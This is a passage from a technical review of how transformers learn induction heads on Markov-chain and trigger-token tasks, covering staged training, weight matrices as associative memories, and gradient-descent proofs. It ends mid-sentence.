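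Edelman and colleagues generated the data themselves, so they could add unigram-only sequences without changing the others. We can therefore conclude that the added sequences caused the induction head to form later. How the sequences caused the delay is less clear. Edelman and colleagues say in the abstract only that the simpler solution "may delay" the final one, and the experiment is compatible with at least two mechanisms.

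In their interpretation, the network first learns the unigram solution, which then delays its learning of the better one. But the added sequences also favor attending to every token, because the best estimate on a unigram-only chain uses the whole sequence. An induction head uses only the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which may be a third of them, so its estimate is noisier. The added sequences therefore discourage selective attention throughout training, even if the network never gets stuck at an early solution. In the original task, exactly equal rows practically never occur, although some chains come close, so the delay there could be smaller or have a different cause.

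The unigram solution also can't be the only reason for the plateau. With eight states and shorter sequences, where counting tokens gives almost no advantage over uniform guessing, Edelman and colleagues saw no clear unigram stage but still found a plateau before the final drop. Explaining why training slows there requires analyzing the gradients, which they attempted with their minimal model.

According to the blog post, however, the mixed group ended with a somewhat lower loss on the original distribution. This seems natural because the original chains often have unequal token frequencies, which doubly stochastic chains never have. The unigram sequences delayed the circuit but may have made the final predictor better suited to the original chains.

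### Trigrams

Edelman and colleagues also trained networks on chains of order 2, for which the best predictor counts trigrams. Three states give nine possible contexts, each with its own row of probabilities. The networks had two layers with three heads each, and the sequences had 200 tokens.

Training went through four stages, in which the predictions were close to those of the uniform, unigram, bigram and finally trigram predictor. Long plateaus separated the drops in loss, and the final loss was close to the Bayesian optimum. So the networks again learned to use one more token of context at a time, even though neither unigram nor bigram counting was correct for these chains. In the blog post, Edelman and colleagues report that one first-layer head attended one step back and another attended two steps back.

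The preprint concludes that single-head networks fail to do better than the bigram predictor. The NeurIPS version adds a correction, saying that the single-head runs didn't converge to a low loss and citing the later experiments in which Rajaraman and colleagues succeeded with longer training.

Other failed runs are also hard to interpret, because a network on a long plateau has the same flat loss curve as one that has reached its limit, and only more training can distinguish them. The one-layer control is more convincing than the single-head result because Edelman and colleagues trained it for so long and another group obtained the same result.

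### Other architectures

That group's paper, *From Markov to Laplace*, repeated the main task with transformers and with Mamba, which processes a sequence one token at a time and has no attention. As in the original experiments, a two-layer transformer came close to the optimal predictor and a one-layer transformer failed. Using linear attention, which omits the softmax, made little difference. But a single layer of Mamba matched the optimal predictor more closely than the two-layer transformer did.

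Mamba's equations suggest how one layer can be enough. It keeps a matrix $H_t$ as its memory and updates it at every token:

$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + \tilde{x}_t\, b_t^\top, \qquad y_t = H_t\, c_t .$$

Before each update, short convolutions mix the current token with the few before it. Suppose they set $\tilde{x}_t$ to the one-hot vector of the current token and $b_t$ to that of the previous token. With $a_t = 1$, so that nothing decays, $H_t$ is a running table of transition counts. If $c_t$ is the one-hot vector of the current token, multiplying $H_t$ by $c_t$ gives the counts for that token's successors. For the nine-token example from the first section, these counts are (1, 3), and smoothing them gives the optimal prediction.

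Mamba's convolution acts as a previous-token head. In experiments, the full model failed without it, while a simplified version that kept the convolution but dropped the gating and nonlinearities performed as well as the full model. For a chain of order $r$, the convolution had to cover at least $r+1$ tokens, enough for the current token and its $r$ predecessors.

These results provide little evidence about the stages of training, since they mainly compare trained networks with the optimal predictor. The evidence described here that unigram data delay the circuit comes only from Edelman and colleagues. Both groups trained their transformers with AdamW. Edelman and colleagues trained their minimal model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and it too learned in two stages, but this doesn't establish that a full transformer would do so with the same optimizer.

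### More states

The largest chains in Edelman and colleagues' experiments had eight states, and for these the unigram stage was visible only after they doubled the sequence length to 200 tokens. A rough calculation explains why. The stationary distribution of a random chain gets closer to uniform as the number of states grows, so knowing the exact token frequencies lowers the loss by only about 0.05 with eight states, compared with 0.13 with two. Estimating the frequencies from 100 tokens adds about 0.035 to the loss, which cancels most of that gain, while estimating them from 200 tokens adds half as much.

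The bigram predictor needs even more data. A chain with $k$ states has $k^2$ transition probabilities, so Edelman and colleagues estimate that the sequence length must grow roughly with $k^2$. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion transitions to estimate, far more than any training sequence could cover.

In real text, most words have relatively few likely successors, and a network can store the transitions that all documents share (global bigrams) in its weights. An induction head in a language model therefore has to improve on global bigrams as well as on in-context token counts. It can also be useful after a single earlier match, such as when a rare name recurs. Neither is true of the Markov task, so we can't assume that language models go through the same stages in the same order. Edelman and colleagues leave stage-wise learning on natural language to future work.

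## Weight matrices as associative memories

A year before Edelman and colleagues' experiments, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) studied sequences that combine global bigrams, which are transitions that hold in every sequence, with a few transitions that hold in only one. A network therefore needs both in-weights and in-context learning. In *Birth of a Transformer*, they also found a way to determine what each weight matrix has learned, which let them follow the parts of the circuit separately during training.

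### A task with trigger tokens

Bietti and colleagues took the global transitions from a small Shakespeare corpus. They measured how often each of 65 characters follows each other character and used these frequencies as a Markov chain. In every sequence, a few characters, called triggers, are exceptions to this chain. Each trigger gets an output token, drawn at random for that sequence, which follows it every time. If the triggers are a and t and their outputs are b and s, every a in the sequence leads to b and every t to s, while transitions from all other characters follow the Shakespeare frequencies. Outputs are redrawn for each sequence, so a may lead to k in the next one.

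The triggers can be fixed, with the same characters used throughout training, or random, with each sequence having its own. A trigger's output is unpredictable the first time, but at every later occurrence, an induction head can copy it from the context. The in-context accuracy is the share of these later outputs that the network predicts correctly. A single earlier match is enough to predict the output, unlike in the Markov-chain task.

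Transformers with two layers, one head per layer and MLPs reached over 99% in-context accuracy with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones. One-layer transformers reached about 55%. That is far above random guessing, perhaps because the output of a frequent trigger is also frequent in the sequence, so counting tokens helps.

With fixed triggers, the attention maps showed the second-layer head searching for earlier matches only when the current token was a trained trigger, so the list of triggers was stored in the weights. With random triggers, the head was active for every repeated token, and the network then had to select between the retrieved token and the global bigram prediction.

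### Storing pairs in a matrix

Bietti and colleagues describe each weight matrix as an associative memory, a sum of outer products that link input vectors $u_i$ to output vectors $v_j$:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top .$$

The score $v_j^\top W u_i$ measures how strongly the matrix links $i$ to $j$. It is exactly $\alpha_{ij}$ if the input vectors are orthonormal and the output vectors are too. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthonormal. Dot products between different vectors are typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude in $d$ dimensions, or 0.09 for $d = 128$.

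Suppose that a matrix stores three pairs with strength 1, so $W = v_1u_1^\top + v_2u_2^\top + v_3u_3^\top$. Let the inputs overlap slightly, with $u_1 \cdot u_2 = 0.1$ and $u_1 \cdot u_3 = -0.05$. Multiplying $W$ by $u_1$ gives

$$W u_1 = v_1 + 0.1\,v_2 - 0.05\,v_3 .$$

If the outputs overlap too, with $v_1 \cdot v_2 = 0.1$, $v_1 \cdot v_3 = -0.05$ and $v_2 \cdot v_3 = 0.1$, the scores of the three outputs are 1.01, 0.20 and −0.09. The correct output still has by far the highest score, although none of the vectors are exactly orthogonal.

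More pairs add more noise. With 65 pairs in 128 dimensions, a wrong output typically scores about 0.14 above or below zero, and the highest of the 64 wrong scores is about 0.33, still well below 1. In 16 dimensions, the highest wrong score would be about 1.4, so recall would usually fail. This fits an experiment in which Bietti and colleagues trained a single matrix of the circuit at different sizes. The matrix learned faster in higher dimensions, and with 128 dimensions it learned within a few updates at a well-chosen learning rate.

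How many pairs fit depends on what counts as recall. If the product $Wu_i$ must resemble the stored vector, the limit is roughly $d$ pairs, because the noise in the product has a length of about $\sqrt{n/d}$ for $n$ pairs. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) gives this limit for reliable recall. If the network only has to pick the output with the highest score, it compares one direction at a time. The noise in each direction is about $\sqrt{n}/d$, so the limit is closer to $d^2$. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) cites a proof that the simple sum of outer products works when $d^2$ is well above $n(\log n)^4$. The larger capacity depends on small overlaps between the vectors, since exactly orthogonal vectors would allow only $d$ pairs, as *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026)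 points out. The same paper shows that gradient training can approach this larger capacity over many steps.

This suggests that a large vocabulary isn't in itself an obstacle for an induction head. By the same rough calculation, with 50,000 pairs in 2,000 dimensions, the highest wrong score would be about half the right one. But real attention heads compare queries and keys in far fewer dimensions. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) derives how large the total key dimension must be for attention to select the right items in every context.

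### Why gradient descent builds such matrices

Consider a single matrix $W$ that predicts the next token $y$ from the current token $z$, with fixed random vectors $u_z$ for inputs and $v_k$ for outputs. Token $k$ gets the score $\xi_k = v_k^\top W u_z$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\hat p(k \mid z)$. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $\xi_k$ is $\hat p(k \mid z)$, minus 1 if $k$ is the actual next token. The derivative of $\xi_k$ with respect to $W$ is the outer product $v_k u_z^\top$. Multiplying the two and averaging over the data gives the gradient of the population loss:

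$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\hat p(k \mid z) - p(k \mid z)\big)\, v_k u_z^\top\Big].$$

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so each update strengthens the link from $z$ to $k$ if the network gives $k$ too low a probability, and weakens it if the probability is too high. The trained matrix is therefore its starting value plus a weighted sum of outer products, which is an associative memory. In English text, q is almost always followed by u. If $W$ starts at 0, each of the 65 characters has probability 1/65, so the first update adds nearly the full step to the link from q to u and subtracts 1/65 of a step from each other link from q. The updates stop once the predictions match the data.

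Inside a transformer, the input to a matrix comes from the residual stream, which mixes the current token's vector with much that is irrelevant to the prediction. For a general input $x$, Bietti and colleagues rewrite the gradient as

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_k p(y=k)\, v_k (\hat\mu_k - \mu_k)^\top ,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average input when the answer is $k$ and $\hat\mu_k$ is the average input weighted by how much probability the network gives to $k$. Anything in the input that is unrelated to the answer has the same average in both terms and cancels.

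Their example is an input $x = u_y + p_t$, the sum of the answer token's vector and the vector of a random position $t$. If all $N$ tokens are equally likely and $W$ starts at zero, $\hat\mu_k$ is the overall average $\bar x$. Both $\mu_k$ and $\bar x$ contain the average position vector, so the difference is $\mu_k - \bar x = u_k - \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average token vector. One step of size $\eta$ gives the right token a score of $\frac{\eta}{N}(1 - \frac1N)$ and every other token $-\frac{\eta}{N^2}$. With four tokens, these are $3\eta/16$ and $-\eta/16$. The scores don't depend on the position, so the right token always ranks first after a single step.

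The cancellation is exact only with unlimited data and orthogonal vectors, but the approximation seems good enough in practice. When Bietti and colleagues estimated these averages from samples of the trigger task, tens of thousands of tokens were enough to identify many of the right output tokens. Even with unlimited data, a matrix can't give a combination of two tokens an output of its own, because $W(u_i + u_j) = Wu_i + Wu_j$. That would require a nonlinear layer such as an MLP.

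### The circuit as a set of memories

To identify the memories clearly, Bietti and colleagues simplified their two-layer transformer. They froze all token and position vectors at random values, merged each query matrix with its key matrix, and replaced the MLPs with a single linear feed-forward layer after the second attention layer. They also froze the first layer's value and output matrices and the second layer's value matrix. Multiplying a vector by a fixed random matrix gives a new vector that is nearly orthogonal to the old one. A copied token therefore gets a different vector from the current token, much as the hand-built construction keeps the two in separate blocks. Write $\tilde u_k$ for token $k$ as copied by the first layer and $\hat u_k$ for token $k$ as passed on by the second. The network can then solve the task with four memories:

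| Matrix | Memory | Function |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer keys, $W_K^1$ | $\sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$ | links each position to the one before it (previous-token head) |
| Second-layer keys, $W_K^2$ | $\sum_k u_k\, \tilde u_k^\top$ | links the current token $k$ to positions whose predecessor was $k$ |
| Second-layer output, $W_O^2$ | $\sum_k v_k\, \hat u_k^\top$ | turns an attended token $k$ into a prediction of $k$ |
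| Feed-forward layer, $W_F$ | $\sum_{i,j} \log \pi_b(j \mid i)\, v_j u_i^\top$ | stores the global bigram probabilities $\pi_b$ |

The sum in the second row runs over the possible triggers. Multiplying either key matrix by a larger constant sharpens the attention, as raising $b$ and $c$ did in the two-layer construction. If the triggers are fixed, the feed-forward layer can leave them out, and the induction head can predict their outputs.

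This table is a hypothesis about what the network learns in training, and Bietti and colleagues tested it with memory recall probes. For each pair in a target memory, a probe multiplies the trained matrix by the input vector and checks whether the intended partner has the highest score. The result is the fraction of pairs recalled correctly. For the feed-forward layer, they measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the true global bigrams. A probe can therefore show that a matrix has learned its target memory while the network's predictions are still poor, which the loss and attention maps cannot show.

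They also trained a more realistic version with layer normalization, a nonlinear MLP and no frozen weights, and its loss and probes behaved similarly. With four heads per layer, one first-layer head did most of the previous-token copying, but several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour. In such a network, it would be hard to say which matrix should hold which memory.

### Which matrix has to be learned first

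Bietti and colleagues then froze some of the trained matrices for the first 300 updates and observed what the others learned. They removed the feed-forward layer and scored only the outputs of repeated triggers, so the global bigrams had no effect. The runs used five random triggers and new sequences of 256 tokens at every update.

The two key matrices learned nothing when the output matrix $W_O^2$ was frozen, but the output matrix still learned its memory when both key matrices were frozen. In that case attention is almost uniform, so the network only has an average of all the tokens in the sequence. This is not enough for good predictions, but the average always includes the correct output token, while other tokens appear no more often than usual. Over many sequences, the output matrix can learn to associate a token's presence in the average with that token being the correct output.

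The reverse order fails because, while $W_O^2$ is still random, attending a little more to the right position in the second layer would not raise the probability of the attended token. The change therefore wouldn't lower the loss, and the gradient wouldn't favour it.

The second layer's key matrix was easier to learn first. It made more progress with the first layer frozen than the first layer's key matrix did with the second layer frozen. The second layer needs the output of the previous-token head, but it can start learning before that head forms because a first layer with uniform attention already copies a mixture of all the earlier tokens, which contains a weak trace of the trigger. Training both matrices together worked better still, possibly because each improvement in one layer gives the other a clearer signal to learn from.

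The freezing experiments are stronger evidence about order than training curves, because they test the effect of changing what the network can learn. They show that the key matrices depend on the output matrix in this architecture. They don't show that every induction head develops from the output backwards, and other models discussed later have a different order.

The first-layer keys also stored the links for the first 64 positions much faster than those for later ones. The circuit needs the previous-token head to work at only one earlier occurrence of each trigger, and the first occurrence usually comes early in the sequence.

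### Competition with global bigrams

When all parts trained together on every token, the feed-forward layer learned the global bigrams within the first updates. The probe for the output matrix also rose early, but in-context predictions improved only slightly until the slower key matrices caught up. The early, simple solution here is the global bigram predictor, whereas Edelman and colleagues observed an in-context unigram predictor. The current token alone is enough to predict a global bigram, so the feed-forward layer has a clear signal from the start, while the untrained attention layers contribute mostly noise.

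Towards the end of training, the two mechanisms interfered with each other and the probes of $W_O^2$ and $W_F$ got slightly worse. This is probably because the feed-forward layer also receives the induction head's output and can use it to choose between the two predictions. The simple target memories then no longer describe the best solution. The network often favored the retrieved token, unless that token was already one of the most likely under the global bigrams.

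Several changes to the data slowed down the learning of in-context predictions:

- using fewer triggers per sequence
- using only rare characters as fixed triggers
- drawing new triggers for every sequence instead of fixing them

Based on the probes, Bietti and colleagues suspect that the first two changes mainly slow the output matrix, since fewer tokens in the data are outputs of triggers. Random triggers seem to slow the key matrices, which have to store links for many more possible triggers. The first two slowdowns may only reflect less relevant data per update. Bietti and colleagues did not compare runs after equal numbers of trigger outputs, the kind of control that Edelman and colleagues later used. Other studies examine the effects of data frequency and burstiness on different tasks.

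When the training outputs followed the global bigrams instead of being uniform, the probe scores for $W_O^2$ and $W_K^2$ were lower and the network was less accurate on unfamiliar outputs. Training on uniform outputs worked well for both kinds of test. One likely cause is that the feed-forward layer already predicted many of the bigram-like outputs. The gradient is proportional to the prediction error, so when one part of the network predicts a token well, the other parts receive little gradient for learning it.

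Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, studied a version of the task in which the two kinds of knowledge predict different tokens after the same trigger. Half of the occurrences of a trigger are followed by the sequence's output token and the other half by a noise token that is the same in all sequences. The network first learned to predict the noise token and only later formed an induction head, which attended to the triggers followed by the output token and ignored those followed by noise. The trained network gave the noise token a probability of about one half, which is correct for this task. When they removed the second layer's MLP, the probability of the output token rose to about 0.98, so the MLP had stored the global association and the attention layers had learned almost only the in-context one.

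A formula by Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, describes how the two predictions combine if a network consists of the memories in the table and attends sharply. Let $q$ be the current token and $f(v)$ the number of times that $v$ has followed it in the sequence. Apart from a small correction at the first position, the score of $v$ is

$$\xi_v \approx \log \pi_b(v \mid q) + \tau\, \frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')},$$

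where $\tau$ is the strength of the output matrix. Suppose that $q$ has been followed three times by X and once by Y, while the global probabilities are 0.01 for X and 0.2 for Y. The scores are $-4.6 + 0.75\tau$ and $-1.6 + 0.25\tau$, so the network prefers X only if $\tau$ is above about 6. The in-context term depends on proportions and not on the amount of evidence. A token that has followed $q$ once out of one time gets the same bonus as a token that has followed it ten times out of ten, although the second case is much better evidence that $q$ is a trigger.

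Wang and Sato tested this on pairs of capitals and countries. After training, they gave the network 1,000 prompts in which a capital was followed by one unfamiliar partner several times and then by another. The more often a partner occurred, the more often the network predicted it, and the preference switched when the two were about equally frequent. The network sometimes answered from its global knowledge instead, especially when the two partners were equally frequent or when one made up nearly all the occurrences. The formula explains the equal-frequency case, because each partner then gets only half of $\tau$, but it predicts the opposite when one partner dominates.

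### Three gradient steps

Bietti and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps are enough to build the circuit. The steps train $W_O^2$, then $W_K^2$, then $W_K^1$, all of which start at zero. Each sequence has length $T$ and ends with the second occurrence of a single trigger, and the network has to predict the output that comes next.

In the first step, attention is uniform, so the input to $W_O^2$ is an average over the whole sequence. Sequences whose answer is $k$ differ systematically from the full set only in the token after the first trigger, which is always $k$ and makes up $1/T$ of the average. By the cancellation described above, the other tokens average out, and the gradient links $\hat u_k$ to $v_k$ with a strength of about $\eta/(NT)$. The uniform first layer also adds some unwanted links. Predictions are still close to random because nothing distinguishes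 the output token from the others in the average.

In the second step, the output matrix can already turn an attended token into a prediction of that token, so more attention to the position after the first trigger would lower the loss. The gradient moves the second layer's keys towards the trigger, because that position contains more of it than an average position does. For example, let $T = 100$ and let the output token be at position 50. The first layer averages all tokens up to each position, so the trigger makes up 1/50, or 0.020, of the copied mixture at position 50. Its share is zero before position 49 and shrinks after position 50, so the average over all positions is only about 0.007. This difference is small but systematic, so $W_K^2$ links the trigger as a query to the trigger as a copied token.

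The second layer now attends to every position from the first trigger onwards, because all their mixtures contain it. The third step sharpens this. The loss would fall if the copied trigger were concentrated at the position right after it, which requires the first layer to attend one step back from there. The gradient therefore links position $t$ to position $t-1$, with a strength proportional to

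$$\frac{1}{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right) P(\text{first trigger is at } t-1).$$

Large step sizes then make both attention patterns sharp.

The result depends on strong idealizations. It assumes unlimited data, effectively orthogonal vectors, equally likely characters and no feed-forward layer. In the second step, the keys contain only the first layer's output, while the queries and values contain only the original tokens and positions. In the third step, a linear approximation replaces the second layer's softmax, and first-layer attention depends only on positions. The proof also needs the vocabulary size $N$ to be much larger than $T^2$, where $T$ is the sequence length, because the signal in the second step is of order $1/T$ and the error bound is of order $T/N$. In the experiments, $N$ was 65 and $T$ was 256, which makes the error bound about a thousand times the signal, ignoring constants.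 Bietti and colleagues note that a finer analysis could tighten the bound, and the network did learn, so the bound is probably very loose.

More importantly, the proof imposes the order of the steps. It shows that each memory can be learned once the previous ones exist, which agrees with the freezing experiments, but it doesn't show that simultaneous training would follow the same order. It also doesn't explain how long each stage takes, since the step sizes can be chosen freely. The gradient for $W_K^2$ is proportional to the strength of $W_O^2$, and the gradient for $W_K^1$ is proportional to the product of the strengths of the other two. If all three start near zero, $W_K^1$ hardly changes until the others have grown, which may help explain the plateau. Proofs with less rigid schedules and theories of the whole training path develop this idea further.

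### Positions and shortcuts

Because of the factor $1/t$ in the last step, the link from a position to its predecessor gets weaker towards the end of the sequence and is missing where the first trigger never occurs. Wang and Sato confirmed this in a network trained on 256-token sequences. Its first layer failed to store most of the links beyond position 128.

They then replaced the absolute positions with relative ones, so that the first layer's keys contain the distance to the current token. The previous-token head now needs a link between each token and the distance "one back", and examples from all positions contribute to the same link. In the same three-step analysis, its strength no longer depends on the position, and the trained network stored over 90% of the links. Wang and Sato also trained both versions on sequences of 128 tokens and tested them on sequences of 256:

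| Position encoding | Accuracy, first 128 positions | Accuracy, all 256 | Previous-token attention, first 128 | Previous-token attention, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Relative | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

With absolute positions, attention to the previous token collapsed, but accuracy fell only slightly. This makes sense if most triggers first occur early, where the head still works. The relative version fails for tokens that never occurred in training, because it links the distance to particular tokens. Edelman and colleagues' construction avoids this by using a distance vector that works for every token.

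Absolute positions can also offer a shortcut that makes an induction head unnecessary. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, used sequences with $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, a trigger and its output, another $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, and the trigger again. If $\ell = 3$, the final trigger is at position 9 and the answer is always at position 5. A network can solve the task by copying from position 5 when it reaches position 9, without matching the two triggers. It then fails on sequences where the two runs of irrelevant tokens differ in length.

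One gradient step on the key matrix stores both solutions at once, as a sum of a positional memory and an induction memory, and the stronger one determines the predictions. If $\ell$ varies between training sequences, the positional memory splits into a separate link for each length, while the induction memory is the same for all lengths and keeps its full strength. Kawata and colleagues measure the balance by the ratio

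$$R = \frac{\max_\ell q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell},$$

where $q_\ell$ is the probability of length $\ell$. For a single length, $R = 1$. For lengths from 3 to 8 with equal probability, it is 0.27. With several possible triggers, the induction memory has to be divided among them, so the network learns the general solution only if $R$ is below a threshold proportional to one over the number of triggers. Three-layer transformers trained in the usual way with AdamW showed the same trend, but with a less sharp transition.

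Kawata and colleagues' theorem also covers limited data, a case Bietti and colleagues had not resolved. The number of sequences it requires grows with the fifth power of the vocabulary size and is far larger than the 8,192 they used in their small experiments. Kawata and colleagues used a single attention layer and included each token's predecessor in its input vector, so the network didn't have to learn a previous-token head.

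## Proofs for staged gradient descent

In their three-step proof, Bietti and colleagues train one matrix at a time and keep the others fixed. Several groups have used similar staging to prove that gradient descent can build an induction head for Markov chains. Edelman and colleagues' minimal model is the simplest of these networks, and it is small enough that we can follow each weight through the first two steps.

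### The minimal model

Let $E$ be the matrix whose rows are the one-hot vectors of the $T$ tokens in a sequence. The model computes

$$f(E) = \mathrm{mask}\big(E\,W_k\,(ME)^\top\big)\,E .$$

The matrix $M$ holds the weights for each distance back, with $v_1$ everywhere on its diagonal, $v_2$ just below the diagonal, and so on. Row $s$ of $ME$ is therefore a mixture of the tokens up to position $s$, in which the token $n$ steps back has weight $v_{n+1}$. $W_k$ compares these mixtures with the current token, and the mask removes later positions. Without a softmax, the results simply add up. At position $p$, token $i$ gets the score

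$$f_{p,i} = \sum_{s \le p} \mathbf{1}[x_s = i] \sum_{n=0}^{s-1} v_{n+1}\, W_k(x_p, x_{s-n}).$$

In the earlier nine-token sequence 1 2 1 1 2 1 2 2 1, if $v = (0,1,0,\dots)$ and $W_k$ is the identity matrix, a position counts only if its predecessor equals the current token. The scores of 1 and 2 are then their bigram counts, 1 and 3. If $v = (1,0,0,\dots)$ and every entry of $W_k$ is 1, all positions count equally, and the scores are the unigram counts, 5 and 4. A third setting, which matters for training, has all the weights equal to the same constant $c$. Position $s$ then contributes $sc^2$ to its token's score, so the scores are $23c^2$ and $22c^2$. This still counts tokens, with more weight on recent ones, so a network with equal weights is already close to a unigram predictor.

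### Two steps of gradient descent

Edelman and colleagues calculated the first two steps from this starting point for chains with two states. Let $a = P_{11}$ and $b = P_{22}$, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They used a margin loss, which is zero only when the correct token's score exceeds the other token's by a set margin. With a very large margin, the loss never reaches zero, so it is linear in the scores. Each step then raises the correct token's score relative to the average score.

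In a long sequence, most pairs of positions are so far apart that their tokens are practically independent once we know the chain. The largest terms in the gradient therefore depend on the stationary distribution $\pi$. With learning rate $\eta$, the first step increases the entries of $W_k$ by about

$$\frac{c\,\eta\, T^2}{6}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_1^2(\pi_1-\pi_2)(a-\tfrac12)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{c\,\eta\, T^2}{6}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_1\pi_2(\pi_1-\pi_2)(a-\tfrac12)\big]$$

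on and off the diagonal. The expectations are 0.045 and 0.011, so the diagonal grows about four times as fast. Sequences with many 1s usually come from chains in which 1 tends to follow itself, so counting tokens predicts quite well what follows a 1. The diagonal entry gives these sequences more weight. The second layer thus starts to match identical tokens because of token frequencies, before the first layer can identify predecessors.

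The first step increases the position weights by about

$$\frac{c\,\eta}{T}\cdot\frac{(T-j+1)(T-j+2)}{2}\cdot 0.114 \qquad\text{for } v_j .$$

The middle factor is the number of comparisons that involve $v_j$. For $T = 100$, this is 5,050 for the current token and 4,950 for the token one step back. The entry for the current token grows most, but only 2% more than the entry for the token one step back, because short distances fit into a sequence more often than long ones. This step does not identify the useful distance. It also changes $v$ much less than $W_k$, since $v$ grows by order $T$ and $W_k$ by order $T^2$. At $T = 100$, the diagonal of $W_k$ grows by roughly $78\,c\eta$ and $v_1$ by less than $6\,c\eta$.

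In the second step, the surplus on the diagonal of $W_k$ changes the gradient for $v$. The weight for $n$ steps back now grows if the token at position $s$ tends to equal the next token when the token $n$ steps before $s$ equals the current token. The gradient therefore depends on how well each distance predicts, and $v_2$, the weight for one step back, becomes the largest.

### The odd/even pattern

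We can derive the gain for each distance exactly when $a = b$. With $\lambda = 2a-1$, two tokens $n$ steps apart are equal with probability $(1+\lambda^n)/2$. Suppose the token $n$ steps before $s$ equals the current token, which happens half the time, and that $s$ is far in the past. The token at $s$ has moved $n$ steps away from this shared value and the next token has moved one step, so they are equal with probability $(1+\lambda^{n+1})/2$. Subtracting the 1/2 expected by chance leaves a gain of

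$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\lambda^{n+1}}{2} = \frac{\lambda^{n+1}}{4}.$$

For uniform $a$, $\lambda$ is uniform between −1 and 1. The average gain is zero when $n$ is even and $1/(4(n+2))$ when $n$ is odd, which gives 1/12 for one step back, 1/20 for three and 1/28 for five.

The sign of $\lambda$ explains this. A chain with positive $\lambda$ tends to repeat its state, while one with negative $\lambda$ tends to alternate. In an alternating chain, tokens two steps apart are usually equal although neighbours usually differ, so looking two steps back gives the wrong prediction, which cancels the benefit of doing so in repeating chains. Looking three steps back gives the right prediction in both kinds of chain, though with weaker evidence.

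When $a$ and $b$ vary independently, token frequencies add about 0.091 to the gain at every distance. Evaluating the leading terms for the original distribution gives these gains per comparison:

| Steps back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 0.102 | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.105 | 0.089 | 0.091 |

The paper's closed form for one step back has a sign error, but its conclusion that one step back has the largest gain still holds. In the lemma, "dominant" means only that $v_2$ is the largest weight. With the settings used in the paper's illustrations ($c = 0.02$, $\eta = 0.03$ and $T = 100$), the leading terms make $v_2$ only about 3% larger than $v_1$ after two steps.

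Edelman and colleagues then found the pattern in full two-layer transformers with softmax attention. Shortly before the second drop in loss, the first layer's position scores alternated over the most recent positions, with higher values at odd distances. In a run with two states, the alternation was visible after 64,000 sequences. This is good evidence that the calculation describes part of how the first layer learns, because the finished circuit only needs to look one step back, which gives no reason to expect a higher score at distance three than at distance two.

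### A curriculum that finishes in two steps

After the two steps above, the network is still far from the bigram predictor. To reach it in two steps, Edelman and colleagues used curriculum learning, changing the training data between the steps. The first step uses the original chains, and the second uses only chains with $a = b$ between $\tfrac12-\epsilon$ and $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, which are close to a series of fair coin flips. For these chains $|\lambda| \le 2\epsilon$, so higher powers of $\lambda$ are very small. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the average gain for one step back is about 40 times that for three. The second step also applies full weight decay, which erases the old weights and leaves only the new gradient. For very long sequences, the output is then the bigram count times a factor of order $\epsilon^4$, with an error of order $\epsilon^6$.

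The main text of the preprint says that the first step needs the larger learning rate, and suggests that this may explain why the second phase takes so long in experiments. In the formal statement, however, the first step has the smaller rate, of order $1/T^2$, and the second has a rate of order $1/T$. These rates fit the gradients, which are of order $T^2$ for $W_k$ and $T$ for the position weights $v$. They also support the suggested explanation better, because $v$ changes more slowly than $W_k$ if both share one learning rate.

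The calculation is also consistent with the finding that transformers trained on doubly stochastic chains show no unigram plateau. For two states, these are the chains with $a = b$. In that case, the terms of order $T^2$ in the first step disappear, as does the strong gradient on the position weights, and only the diagonal of $W_k$ keeps a leading term.

The minimal model is less useful for explaining the plateau, because it mostly lacks that long delay. When Edelman and colleagues trained it with cross-entropy, it spent little or no time at the unigram stage before reaching the bigram solution. They suggest that if the gradient for $W_k$ is small, the entries of $W_k$ stay nearly equal and the network keeps counting tokens, and they believe a similar mechanism operates in transformers.

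### Finding a hidden parent

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, kept the softmax and proved a result for any number of states $k$. In their task, each position $i$ has at most one parent, an earlier position $p(i)$. The parents are the same in all sequences, and the network has to learn them. Each sequence has a new random transition matrix $P$, and the token at $i$ is sampled from $P$ given the token at $p(i)$. Tokens without a parent are drawn from the stationary distribution of $P$, except the last token, which is uniformly random. The network predicts the token that follows it.

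If $p(i) = i-1$, the task is the Markov-chain task except that the last token is random, and attending to the parent requires a previous-token head. If only the even positions have parents, and each one's parent is the position just before it, the sequence consists of question-and-answer pairs that follow a hidden rule.

Nichani and colleagues train only two matrices of a concatenating transformer. $A^{(1)}$ contains a score for every pair of positions and determines the first layer's attention. $A^{(2)}$ compares the last token with the tokens that the first layer has copied. $A^{(1)}$ starts at zero, so each position attends evenly to itself and all earlier positions. $A^{(2)}$ starts at a small multiple $\beta_0$ of the identity. Gradient descent first trains $A^{(1)}$ alone and then $A^{(2)}$ alone.

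Suppose that position $i$ attends slightly more to position $j$. The mixture stored at $i$ now contains more of the token $x_j$, so in sequences that end in this token, the second layer attends more to $i$ and predicts $x_i$ with higher probability. The loss falls if $x_i$ is a likely successor of $x_j$ under the current chain. Averaged over chains and sequences, the pull towards $j$ is proportional to $\beta_0$ times

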